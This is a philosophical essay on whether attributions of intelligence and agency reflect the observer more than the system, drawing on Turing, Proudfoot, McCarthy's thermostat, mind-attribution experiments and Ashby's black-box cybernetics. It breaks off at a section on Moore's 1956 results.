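# Whether Judgements of Agency and Intelligence Reflect the Observer More Than the System

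## What it means to say that judging intelligence tests the judge

People call other people, dogs and chess programs intelligent, and some biologists have recently said the same of single cells. People also say that these things want something or are trying to do something. These judgements depend partly on the thing judged and partly on whoever is judging, and philosophers, engineers and biologists have argued for decades about how much each matters. The biologist Michael Levin (2023) writes in *Bioelectric networks* that assigning an IQ to any being or object is "in effect, taking an IQ test ourselves".

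An observer who finds no intelligence in something may only have found the limit of their own ability to notice it. Levin thinks humans are good at spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds through three-dimensional space, because our sense organs face outward. He suggests that if we had something like an inward-facing tongue that tasted the chemistry of the blood, we would find it natural to see the liver and kidneys doing remarkably clever things, even though the organs themselves would be no different.

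Levin's remark is wrong about actual IQ tests, which come with an answer key and take little intelligence to mark. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly elementary program that regularly scored close to the human average of 100 on a variety of IQ tests, and suggested that one lesson might be how little intelligence it takes to administer them. They thought Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner converses with a hidden partner, was harder to pass, largely because an intelligent questioner can follow up on earlier answers. Levin's remark does fit that kind of judgement, where there is no answer key. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) directly raises the question of whether it takes intelligence to detect intelligence in animals, plants or machines.

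An earlier paper by the same biologist, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022), goes further and calls estimates of a system's agency "observer-dependent (not absolute)". Yet Levin also holds that experiments can find the correct level of agency for a system. The two claims may be compatible, depending on which of at least three kinds of observer-dependence he means.

### Systems, observers and goals

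A *system* here is any object whose behaviour someone wants to predict or explain, such as a person or an apple tree. Daniel Dennett uses the word in roughly this way in *True Believers* (1981). An *observer* is anything, human or not, that describes, tests or judges a system, and it has its own knowledge, senses, tools and interests. An *attribution* is an observer's judgement that a system has some property, such as intelligence or a goal.

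*Goal* has a thin sense from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In this sense, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach, and to return to when disturbed. The system need not think about that state. Levin gives the example of a salamander's limb, which grows back until it is complete, wherever it was cut, and then stops growing.

*Agency* is the capacity to act towards goals, though people disagree about whether it requires more than that. *Intelligence* is competence at reaching goals or solving problems across varied circumstances. This is close to the definition Levin borrows from the psychologist William James, the ability to reach the same goal by different means. Something that pursues one goal in one fixed way may have a little agency but almost no intelligence.

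Gamez (2021) argues that universal measures of intelligence based on goals and rewards have serious problems, and proposes measuring a system's ability to make accurate predictions instead. Two observers may therefore rank the same pair of systems differently, without either misperceiving them, because they are measuring different things that they both call intelligence.

None of this settles the separate question of whether a system is conscious, that is, whether it feels like anything to be that system. Levin deliberately leaves that question out of the 2023 paper and keeps to capacities that a third party can observe. Levin does believe that consciousness is connected to these capacities, and ties sentience to goal-directed activity, but that is a claim about the world, and a definition should not decide it in advance.

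Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, argue at more length against inferring consciousness from complex behaviour. One of their cases is locked-in syndrome, which can be extremely difficult to diagnose because the patient is completely or almost completely paralysed but generally keeps both cognition and consciousness. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on behaviour, but it doesn't show that intelligence and consciousness are separate, since these patients keep both. To show that, they cite people with unusual senses or brains, such as the colour-blind, or a woman born without a left temporal lobe who finished graduate school. They see no sign that such people are any less conscious than others, but nobody has measured this, so the argument is suggestive at best.

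A simpler reason for keeping the questions apart is that whether a machine counts as intelligent arguably depends on who is asking, whereas hardly anyone would say that about whether a patient is in pain.

### Three readings of the claim

On the *evidential reading*, there is a fact about the system's intelligence or agency, and the observer's limits distort estimates of it. Similarly, if someone looks at a thermometer from an angle and reads 40 °C when the bath water is at 38 °C, their estimate is two degrees too high. JCGM's *measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. The definition also covers cases where people suppose that there is a true value but do not know it, so the size of the error is unknown too. Someone who reads Levin evidentially thinks this is the case with the liver, where there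 is a right answer about how clever it is and our estimate may be far from it.

On the *relational reading*, intelligence or agency is a relation between a system and an observer or frame, as velocity is. A woman sitting in a train that is doing 100 km/h has that velocity relative to the platform and a velocity of zero relative to her seat. Both figures are correct, and how fast she is "really" going has no answer until someone names a frame. Within a frame, though, a claim can still be wrong, as it would be if a man on the platform said she was going 60. If she walks forward at 5 km/h, anyone who knows the train's speed can work out that she passes the platform at 105. A frame doesn't have to be a person, since a rock on the embankment will do. For agency, the frame might consist of choices, such as where to draw a system's boundary and what to count as its goal.

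In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) holds that what an animal believes and wants depends on how it behaves, and would behave, in various environments. He says these relations are part of the fact about the animal's mind, not merely our evidence for it. But they hold between the animal and its environment and don't require an observer, so one can agree with Bennett and still take the evidential reading.

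Dennett draws a similar contrast for belief. A realist thinks asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. An interpretationist thinks it is like asking whether they have style, which people tend to answer with "it all depends what you're interested in". The virus comparison matches the evidential reading, and the style comparison more or less matches the relational one. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to suppose that one must choose between realism and interpretationism.

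On the *projection reading*, the attribution describes nothing in the system, and the observer reads it in, as people see a face in a cloud. Hume, in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), traced the faces we find in the moon and the armies we find in the clouds to a universal human tendency to conceive all beings like ourselves. The cloud's shape helps explain why someone sees a face rather than something else, but nobody expects it to move as a real face would. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), gives a more serious example. People who took lightning for the hammer of Thor or Zeus tried to control it by working out what the gods wanted, and failed.

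Philosophers also use "projection" more loosely. Dreier (1996), in *Projectivism*, distinguishes three views about values that go by this name. The first holds that values are an illusion. The second holds that they are real dispositions to affect people in certain ways, as blue is a disposition to look blue. The third holds that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. Only the first implies that ordinary speakers are mistaken, and it is the model for the projection reading here. The second is closer to the relational reading, since it treats values as real properties that involve both object and perceiver.

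The projection reading can explain why people attribute too much intelligence to systems, but not why they attribute too little. If the word "intelligent" describes nothing in any system, then nobody can overlook intelligence. Levin complains that we do overlook it, so the projection reading cannot be what he means by the IQ test.

The same explanation need not apply to every case. One could attribute the idea that lightning is angry to projection, yet think that judgements about octopuses are based on evidence.

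### The thermostat

Writers on this subject often return to the thermostat because it is simple and people still disagree about it. A basic thermostat has a temperature sensor, a dial and a switch that controls the furnace. With the dial set to 20 °C, the switch closes and starts the furnace when the room cools to, say, 19.5 °C, then opens and stops it when the room reaches 20.5 °C. The furnace burns at a single rate, so the thermostat controls only how long it runs.

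An engineer would describe it more or less like that, and might add that a thermostat on a cold window sill will overheat the house because its sensor responds to the air there. A cybernetician would describe a loop with a goal of 20 °C, in which the gap between the actual and set temperatures switches on the heating and the heating closes the gap. A child might say that the thermostat feels cold and wants to be warm, so it turns the heating on.

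Adults sometimes talk like the child too. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan householders about their heating. One farmer said that once the room is warm "she'll kick off automatically", and from remarks like this Kempton inferred a shared metaphor in which the thermostat is a little person with a switch. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot.

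The engineer, the cybernetician and the child would all predict that the heating will come on if somebody opens a window in January, so watching the furnace will not show which of their descriptions is right, or whether only one of them is.

Some descriptions are wrong, though. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held what he called the valve theory, on which a higher thermostat setting makes the heat come out faster, as with a tap. An informant named Bill compared it to stepping on the gas pedal. If this were right, a cold room would reach 20 °C sooner with the dial at 30 than at 20, but with a furnace that burns at one rate, it takes the same time at either setting. The feedback theory simplifies too, and Kempton thinks the valve theory may serve people well from day to day. But Bill is mistaken about how fast the heat comes out, as anyone can show with a clock and a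 thermometer.

### What would support each reading

Observers differ over the thermostat, but very little follows from that alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports that even J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are any moral facts, admitted that the variety of moral opinion does not directly show he was right. Scientists disagree as well, and few people infer that there are no scientific facts. A quarter or more of a country may believe the valve theory and disagree with the heating engineers, but there is still a fact about the furnace. Agreement doesn't settle much either, since everyone on a hillside may see the same face in the same cloud.

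The evidential reading requires a fact that observers can get wrong. If people underrate cells, some higher rating must be correct, and anyone who makes this claim must explain what makes that rating correct other than another observer's opinion. The reading also requires an explanation of how observers' limits distort their estimates. If both requirements are met, we would expect disagreement to shrink as observers learn more and become less biased. Moral realists expect the same of much moral disagreement, and they agree with their opponents that the troublesome disputes are those that would persist even in ideal conditions.

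The relational reading requires variation to follow a pattern. Its defender must specify the frame, then show that the verdict changes with the frame while the system stays the same, and that observers who share a frame ought to agree. The reading also implies that some apparent disagreements are not real, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for the moral case. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong, Eric says that it is permitted, and each is only reporting a personal attitude, then both can be right and they were never disagreeing. Likewise, if "the thermostat wants warmth" is true relative to the child and false relative to the engineer, the two do not disagree. A relationist can reply that the passenger and the man on the platform do not disagree either, once they mention their frames. That reply is fair, but it would be stronger if agency had a rule for converting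 one observer's verdict into another's, as velocity does.

The projection reading needs a causal account in which the attribution comes from the observer and would arise whether or not the property was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* describes moral projectivism as an account of this kind, in which moral judgements come from emotion and not from tracking a real feature of the world. Such an account does not by itself show that the property is absent. People are quick to see faces, for example, and they are sometimes right. Someone who says that the child merely projects wants onto the thermostat therefore needs a separate argument that the thermostat has no wants.

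Disagreement proves little, and this is clearest when both parties know everything about the device. McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if done conservatively. In the 1983 draft, McCarthy allowed the thermostat exactly three beliefs, which were that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's view an all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the digital computer. Opening up the thermostat would not have settled the disagreement, because both men already knew how it works. McCarthy had chosen it as a limiting case, much as the number 1 is a limiting case of number, precisely because it can be understood without the concept of belief.

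They may have differed over what a belief is, in which case there could still be a fact about whether a thermostat has one. Bennett, for instance, would attribute beliefs and wants only where doing so unites behaviour that no simpler description unites, as with an animal that gets food in many ways in response to many cues. A thermostat has one kind of trigger and one kind of response, so by that standard it has no beliefs. If Bennett's standard is right, McCarthy understood how a thermostat works but was wrong to say it has beliefs, because he was mistaken about what a belief is.

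## Intelligence as the observer's response

Nobody in the quarrel over the thermostat thought it was clever, perhaps because they all knew how it worked. Alan Turing thought this kind of knowledge makes people less inclined to see intelligence in a thing. The last section of *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". In it, he wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's own properties.

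Turing wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in an object if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan. A clock is an example of the first case, and a leaf in the wind is an example of the second. We are tempted to imagine intelligence when an object seems to follow a plan we can't work out. Turing concluded that one man might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second man had found out the rules of its behaviour.

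### The chess experiment

Turing thought that people could try this out with chess, using the equipment of 1948, mostly pencil and paper. He used a "paper machine", a person who follows a written set of rules as a computer follows a program. A person following the rules he had in mind would play "a not very bad game of chess".

In Turing's experiment, A and C are rather poor chess players, and B works the paper machine. B should be a mathematician and a chess player so that he can follow the rules fairly fast. C sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another. The opponent is either A, who plays normally, or B, who plays whatever move the rules produce, and C has to say which. Turing wrote that C may find this quite difficult, and that he had done a less tidy version himself. Elsewhere in the report, he said that playing against such a machine gives "a definite feeling that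 one is pitting one's ...". Proudfoot reprints the passage about the experiment in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* and complains that almost everyone who writes about Turing's test overlooks it.

B and C see the same moves, but when a bishop retreats, C may see caution while B sees the result of some arithmetic. Turing gave no count of games or of right and wrong guesses, so his evidence is anecdotal. The experiment also doesn't quite test the claim he had just made. To test it, he would have needed a second judge who knew the rules, and he would have had to ask both judges whether the opponent was intelligent, not whether it was A.

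Two years later, in the better-known version, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced chess with typed conversation on almost any subject. An interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer tries to pass for the person. Turing's benchmark was a game in which a man tries to pass for a woman, and he asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with the computer as with the man.

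### Proudfoot's reading of Turing

Most commentators have read Turing's 1950 imitation game as a behaviourist test. On the behaviourist view, being intelligent consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, so if a machine converses just as a thinking person would, it thinks, whatever goes on inside it.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks this gets Turing wrong. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), she points out that the game measures what the interrogator concludes, and that an interrogator may be gullible or a programmer lucky. A behaviourist who wanted to test a machine could give it a series of problems, without hiding it, adding a human rival or asking it to deceive anyone.

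A behaviourist may not have to accept this. Nobody has a full list of the behaviours that make up intelligence, so an interrogator might sensibly compare the machine with a known case, the human rival. Hiding the machine stops the interrogator from marking it down for looking like a machine, and Turing said that an "inability to shine in beauty competitions" should not count against it.

Proudfoot's positive view rests on the 1948 report. She takes "emotional concept" to be Turing's term for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose correct application depends partly on how suitable observers respond in suitable conditions. The usual example is colour. On a response-dependence theory of colour, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. A tomato looks red because its surface reflects certain wavelengths, but on this theory a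 tomato that reflected those wavelengths and looked red to nobody would not be red. A similar theory of intelligence would hold that a thing is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal observers in normal conditions.

People can still be wrong about colour on this theory. A ripe tomato doesn't look red in a dark cupboard, and some colour-blind people have trouble telling it from an unripe one, but it is still red because the theory doesn't count darkness or colour-blindness as normal. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, uses this point to resist the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that intelligence is in the eye of the observer, since not every observer is qualified to judge. She adds that Turing made the verdict depend partly on the object's own properties, which suggests to her that he thought intelligence was real. Her view is therefore a version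 of the relational reading in which, unlike with velocity, one frame counts for more than the others.

Proudfoot (2022) gives the most exact statement of the view in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*. On this account, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that has no limits on topic and takes place in the actual world. Passing is sufficient but not necessary, since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail. The actual-world condition answers the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and merely looks them up. It would fool the interrogator, but few people would say that it thinks. Block concedes that nobody could build it, because there are too many conversations to store.

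The philosopher Peter Millican instead reads the 1948 passage as Turing's warning that our own assumptions influence our judgements of intelligence and that we should guard against this. Turing's wording gives this reading some support, because the sentence is about the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent. It could be true even if intelligence were as independent of us as mass is, just as tired people regard their suitcases as heavier without that making weight a response-dependent concept.

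Proudfoot replies that the warning would fit badly with the imitation game, in which the machine succeeds precisely when the interrogator imagines intelligence. She also points out that Turing used "emotional" in more than one way. He called some objections to thinking machines "purely emotional", meaning irrational, but he called the idea of intelligence "emotional rather than mathematical", and nothing else in that last section of the report mentions prejudice. This is a reasonable defence of her reading, but someone worried about prejudice might also have designed a blind comparison with a human, so the texts don't seem to settle the matter.

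The theory could be true even if Turing never held it. It does not go as far as Proudfoot once suggested. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* she wrote that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact that an entity is intelligent for which we could gather evidence. But we could still gather evidence about how average interrogators would respond, just as a paint manufacturer can measure a pigment and work out that it will look red before anybody has looked at it.

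### Who counts as a suitable observer

In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing said that the judges in his test should not be experts on machines. This excludes people who can make more distinctions than most, whereas when we choose whose judgement of colour to trust, we exclude people who can make fewer. A machine might therefore satisfy Turing's judges even if an expert could tell it from a person.

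One argument for excluding experts is that they might identify a machine by something that doesn't show it can't think, such as doing long division too quickly. Being good at telling machines from people is not the same as being good at telling thinkers from non-thinkers. But the theory still needs a reason to prefer the average interrogator's verdict to that of someone who has studied the machine for a year, and being easier to impress is not a good one. The word "average" doesn't provide a reason either, because in the 1950 paper it comes from a forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

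Turing called it absurd to look for the answer to "Can machines think?" in a Gallup poll. Shlomo Danziger reads him as holding that machines are intelligent if human society perceives them so. Proudfoot cites the remark about the poll against this reading. Her own criterion also relies on asking a number of ordinary people what they think, with the important difference that they are asked after a blind trial.

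Turing's remarks on surprise show that he didn't treat every response as equally good. He was answering the objection, which goes back to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we order it to do and so can never surprise us. He said that machines surprised him all the time, but admitted that this was often because he had done his calculations in a "hurried, slipshod fashion", which is no credit to the machine. He thought more of the surprise a teacher feels when a machine does something interesting that nobody had explicitly taught it. We can't distinguish these cases by the feeling of surprise alone. We need to know whether the machine has learned something or the observer has made a mistake, so at least here, the suitable conditions have to include facts about the machine.

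In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 284 people, a mix of undergraduates and paid online participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not given the persona, was chosen 21% of the time.

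Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA looks for keywords in what the user types and turns the user's sentences into questions, or replies with a stock phrase. It passed for the person 23% of the time.

By Proudfoot's criterion, GPT-4.5 thinks, if five minutes is long enough and passing for a person counts as appearing intelligent. Some people will accept that, but ELIZA is a harder case for the criterion. ELIZA runs on a few pages of keyword rules, yet in 23% of its games ordinary interrogators judged it to be the human and the real human to be the program. Proudfoot can fairly reply that this is well below the 50% that guessing would produce, so ELIZA failed. But GPT-4o did no better, even though it can write a working computer program or summarise a contract and ELIZA can do neither. If interrogators' responses determined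 how intelligent these two systems are, the two would be about equally intelligent.

Proudfoot doesn't have to say that GPT-4o and ELIZA are equally intelligent, because she makes success in the game sufficient for thinking but not necessary. However, this means her criterion doesn't apply to machines that fail, so it can't explain how GPT-4o differs from ELIZA. A simpler explanation of the result is that the interrogators were deciding who was human, and a program can seem inhuman because it is too polite or knows too much.

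### Whether understanding a system removes its intelligence

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that our minds contain processes that let us solve problems we consider difficult, and that "intelligence" is our name for "whichever of those processes we don't yet understand". Turing had made a similar point in the 1952 discussion, saying that once one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than as thinking.

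People do talk this way. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, said of the chess computer Deep Blue: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Proudfoot quotes this as an example of a habit that Turing had predicted, in which people watch a machine do something supposedly clever and decide that the task never needed thought. (Dennett, by contrast, treats successful prediction of a certain kind as grounds for calling something an agent.)

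Turing and Minsky may only have been describing when people call something intelligent, and in that case they were probably right. It is much harder to believe that the system itself stops being intelligent once an observer understands how it works. Suppose that C loses to the paper machine in the morning, is impressed, and then has B explain the rules. Nothing on the paper has changed, and the machine would beat C again in the afternoon by the same moves. If it was intelligent in the morning and isn't now, it lost its intelligence only because C learned the rules.

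A relationist can accept that the machine is intelligent relative to C before lunch and not relative to B, just as the woman on the train is moving relative to the platform and not relative to her seat. This view is consistent, but it makes intelligence something like unfamiliarity. It also has an odd consequence for people. If neuroscientists could one day explain and predict everything a physicist does, the physicist would have no intelligence relative to them, although she would still do physics as well as before.

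The response-dependence theory avoids this result because it counts a machine as intelligent if it appears so to average interrogators. The machine therefore stays intelligent when one of them reads the manual. But if everybody learned how chatbots work, the average interrogator might stop being impressed. The theory would then imply that the chatbots had become less intelligent, unless it specified average interrogators as of a particular date. This seems to me the main weakness of the comparison with colour, because someone who learns all about pigments and wavelengths still sees a red tomato, whereas on Turing's account someone who learns the rules stops seeing an intelligent machine.

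Minsky's remark is compatible with there being a fact about whether a system is intelligent. The processes he describes solve hard problems whether or not anybody understands them, and only whether people call them intelligent changes. If intelligence is that sort of competence, explaining a system doesn't make it less intelligent. Deep Blue played just as well after Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. One might conclude that it was less intelligent than it had seemed because it could only play chess, but that would be a discovery about the system rather than the observer.

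### Experiments on people who attribute minds

The best-known experimental materials on this subject come from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all made of cardboard, move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the first group of 34 only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of the 34 told a connected story.

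A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or used similar words, and half said that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escaped from a cell, and in another, parents quarrelled over a child. A follow-up, *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973), asked people to rate the shapes on sets of adjectives and supported the original descriptive findings.

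People often cite this film to show how much observers read into things, but a good deal of what the viewers saw depended on the film itself. The cut-outs had no goals, so viewers who spoke of anger and fear were projecting. Yet they projected in remarkably similar ways, and they told different stories when the film ran backwards. Someone had also planned the movements frame by frame, so viewers who detected a plan were right that there was one, but wrong to attribute it to the cut-outs.

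In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz, Carey Morewedge and colleagues came closer to testing Turing's claim about prediction. They proposed that people attribute humanlike minds to things partly to understand and control them. In one study, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no mention of the owner choosing. Each gadget was described as predictable to some participants and as unpredictable to the rest.

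Participants, who were told to take the questions literally, then rated from 1 to 7 how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference is in the direction Turing would have expected and is unlikely to be due to chance. But both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most participants evidently didn't think either kind of gadget had much of a mind.

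The result also doesn't fully fit Turing's other claim, that we aren't tempted to see intelligence in something that seems to have little underlying plan. A clock that runs away or jumps on its owner for no apparent reason has little plan, yet people attributed slightly more mind to it. Perhaps this is because running away and jumping on someone both look purposeful, regardless of what determines which one the clock does.

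### The same system with different observers

The gadget study doesn't quite hold the system fixed. A clock that its owner can program differs from one that its owner can't, even if both are called Clocky, and participants may have been responding to that difference. In another study, Waytz and colleagues gave some people an incentive to predict an agent's behaviour accurately, and those people anthropomorphised it more. The incentive didn't change the agent, so this is much better evidence that the observer's state matters.

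Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, also kept the system the same. In their first experiment, 122 people wrote a few sentences on why someone might, or might not, believe in God, a task meant to create mental conflict in some of them. They then all watched the same 34-second video of a robot with an actress. Participants who reported more conflict attributed more of a mind to the robot. But they reported the conflict after the video, so seeing a mind in the robot may have caused it.

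Beliefs about a system can have a similar effect. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, describe earlier work in which people followed a robot's gaze more readily when they believed its eye movements reflected human behaviour than when they believed the movements were pre-programmed. In their own experiment, they varied the system instead, showing 160 people a series of faces that changed in steps of 10% from a mechanical-looking robot to a humanoid one, and then to a human. Ratings of mind hardly changed between the two robots, then rose steeply once human features appeared. This shows what observers respond to, but because the faces themselves differed, it can't show how much of a judgement comes from the observer.

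When observers judge the same system differently, something other than the system must be affecting their judgements. If the judgements are meant to estimate one quantity, they can't all be right, and if they shift consistently with a reward or a mood, the observers are biased. A bias towards things that move at human speeds would work the same way. But bias doesn't show that there was nothing to estimate. Suppose two groups of people guess the number of sweets in a jar, and the group that skipped lunch guesses higher. Hunger has biased at least one group, but there is still a number of sweets in the jar. The experiments give no reason to think a robot's intelligence is different in this respect.

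One recent study includes something like a correct answer against which observers' judgements can be checked. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught 598 people, most of whom had never programmed, a simple programming language made of coloured blocks. Across two experiments, participants watched pairs of robots tackle the same maze, with each robot's program displayed beside it, and chose the better program. In some pairs the robots behaved identically in the maze, but one program would have solved many more mazes than the other.

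People tended to prefer whichever of two such programs would solve more mazes, although a behaviourist would have been indifferent between them. That program received 62% of choices in both the first experiment and the second, which analysed 323 of its 400 participants. People also preferred shorter programs, by 89% in the first experiment and 66% in the second, so they do consider the algorithm as well as its performance. They cared more about speed, though, and chose the faster program 96% and 88% of the time. Bigelow and Ullman asked which program was better, not which was more intelligent, and someone might prefer a short program merely because it is tidy. Still, the participants ranked one program above the other even though they could see exactly how both worked, whereas Turing's remark might suggest that people lose interest in such comparisons once they know the rules.

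Bigelow and Ullman also asked some participants directly which program would solve more mazes. They had estimated the answer independently by running the programs on many randomly generated mazes. Participants picked the right program 63% of the time.

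## What an observer can learn from a black box

The people who judged the maze robots could see each robot's program. Observers of cells, animals and other people rarely have anything like that, so they have to rely on what goes in and what comes out. Engineers call something they know only by its inputs and outputs a black box. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) asked what anyone could learn from such a box, and thought the answer applied to brains as well as to electrical equipment.

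Ashby's investigator tries whatever switches the box has and writes down what happens. *The Black Box*, a summary of his chapter, reproduces an entry in which someone accidentally pushes a button marked "!" and the box gets 20 °C hotter. The full record, which Ashby called a protocol, lists the states of the input and output at each moment. The investigator can use patterns in this list to predict the next line, but has no other source of knowledge about the box.

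### A system as a list of variables

An investigator has to decide what to record before recording anything. Ashby therefore defined a system as "any set of variables" that the observer selects, as quoted in *Introducing cybernetics*. A pendulum has a position, a speed, a temperature, a colour, chemical impurities and endless other properties, and nobody studies all of them. A clockmaker and a chemist worried about rust can look at the same pendulum and study two different systems.

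Some lists of variables are still better than others. Ashby wanted a list whose present values determine what comes next. If an observer records only the pendulum's angle, the entry for the bottom of the swing is always zero, but the pendulum sometimes goes left next and sometimes right. Adding the velocity to the list solves this problem, while adding the temperature doesn't. Ashby thought that experimenters spend much of their time changing the list until it works in this way. They choose which variables to record, but whether those variables predict the swing depends on the pendulum.

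### Different machines that behave alike

Even with a good list, an observer may be unable to tell what is in the box. Ashby gave the example of a mechanical device and an electrical one that respond identically. A simple case is a weight on a spring, moving through oil, and a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Their equations are:

m x″ + c x′ + k x = F

L q″ + R q′ + q/C = V

In the first equation, x is how far the weight has moved, F is the force on it, m is its mass, c is the drag of the oil and k is the stiffness of the spring. In the second, q is the charge on the capacitor, V is the voltage, L is the inductance of the coil, R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. The dashes stand for rates of change. If L numerically equals m, R equals c and 1/C equals k, the charge rises and falls exactly as the weight does. Someone could connect each device to a needle on a dial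 and cover the rest. *Glanville's 'Black Box'* (Lance Nizami, 2020) quotes Ashby's statement that two such machines would be "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests applied".

More tests of the same kind would therefore not tell the machines apart, but opening the boxes would. A compass might also work, since the coil produces a magnetic field. The machines are indistinguishable only to an observer who looks at nothing but the two dials, and that observer is missing a fact about what is in the box.

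Whether an observer needs to know a system's internal mechanism to judge its intelligence depends on what intelligence is. If it is competence at reaching goals, two machines that always respond alike are equally intelligent, and an observer who sees only their behaviour misses nothing relevant. If it also requires the right kind of mechanism, that observer could be wrong and never find out. Block imagined a machine that looks up its side of every conversation, and meant it as an example of a system that such an observer would wrongly judge intelligent.

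### Counting the possible machines

In his essay collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003), Heinz von Foerster distinguishes trivial from non-trivial machines. By a machine he means a rule connecting inputs to outputs, whatever carries it out. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, so one that adds 2 always turns 5 into 7. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on its internal state, which an input can change. The same input may therefore produce a different output next time, even though nothing about the machine is random.

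Nizami quotes one of von Foerster's examples, a machine with two states that takes the letters A, U, S and T and answers 0 or 1. Someone types A several times and gets 0 each time, then types U several times and gets 1 each time. They type S and get 1, but when they type S again to check, they get 0, because the first S switched the machine into its other state. The machine answers USA with 111 or 000, depending on its starting state.

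Suppose a machine has four possible inputs and four possible outputs. If it is trivial, a table listing the output for each input describes it completely. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 such tables, and an observer can find the right one by trying each input once.

Now suppose the box also has four internal states. The table needs a row for each combination of input and state, which makes 16 rows. Each row gives an output and the next state, so there are 16 ways to fill in each row. The number of possible tables is 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

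Some of these tables describe machines that behave alike. Renumbering the four states changes the table but not the behaviour, so most machines appear in the count 24 times. If the output never depends on the state, the machine behaves like a trivial one however its state changes, and each of the 256 trivial machines appears more than four billion times in this way. Removing the duplicates still leaves more than 10^17 machines.

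Ashby built a box of this sort. Stuart Umpleby, in *Anecdotes* (2013), remembers it as an aluminium box with two switches and two lights, which gives four switch settings and four patterns of light. Von Foerster recalled that Ashby gave it to some graduate students to work out, and they were still there at six the next morning, "pale and green". Ashby then told them to forget it, because there were 10^126 possibilities. That is far too many for a box with four inputs, four outputs and four states, so either the box was more complicated than von Foerster remembered or the number was wrong. Umpleby says that Ashby himself had spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out the box.

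Von Foerster thought that all the time in the universe would be too short to analyse even relatively simple non-trivial machines. He imagined a computer checking one possibility every microsecond for a machine with 24 states. The same computer would need about 585,000 years for a machine with four states, which is far less than the age of the universe.

The observer doesn't need to check the possible tables one at a time. Each test has four possible results, so an ideal test would rule out three quarters of the remaining tables, and 32 ideal tests would reduce 1.8 × 10^19 tables to one. Real tests are less efficient, partly because the observer can't put the machine into whichever state would be most useful. Still, the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard the problem is, since even twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one object from a million.

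### What Moore proved

In 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what experiments on a machine can and can't establish if the experimenter isn't allowed to open it. He called this restriction "somewhat artificial" in a passage Nizami quotes.

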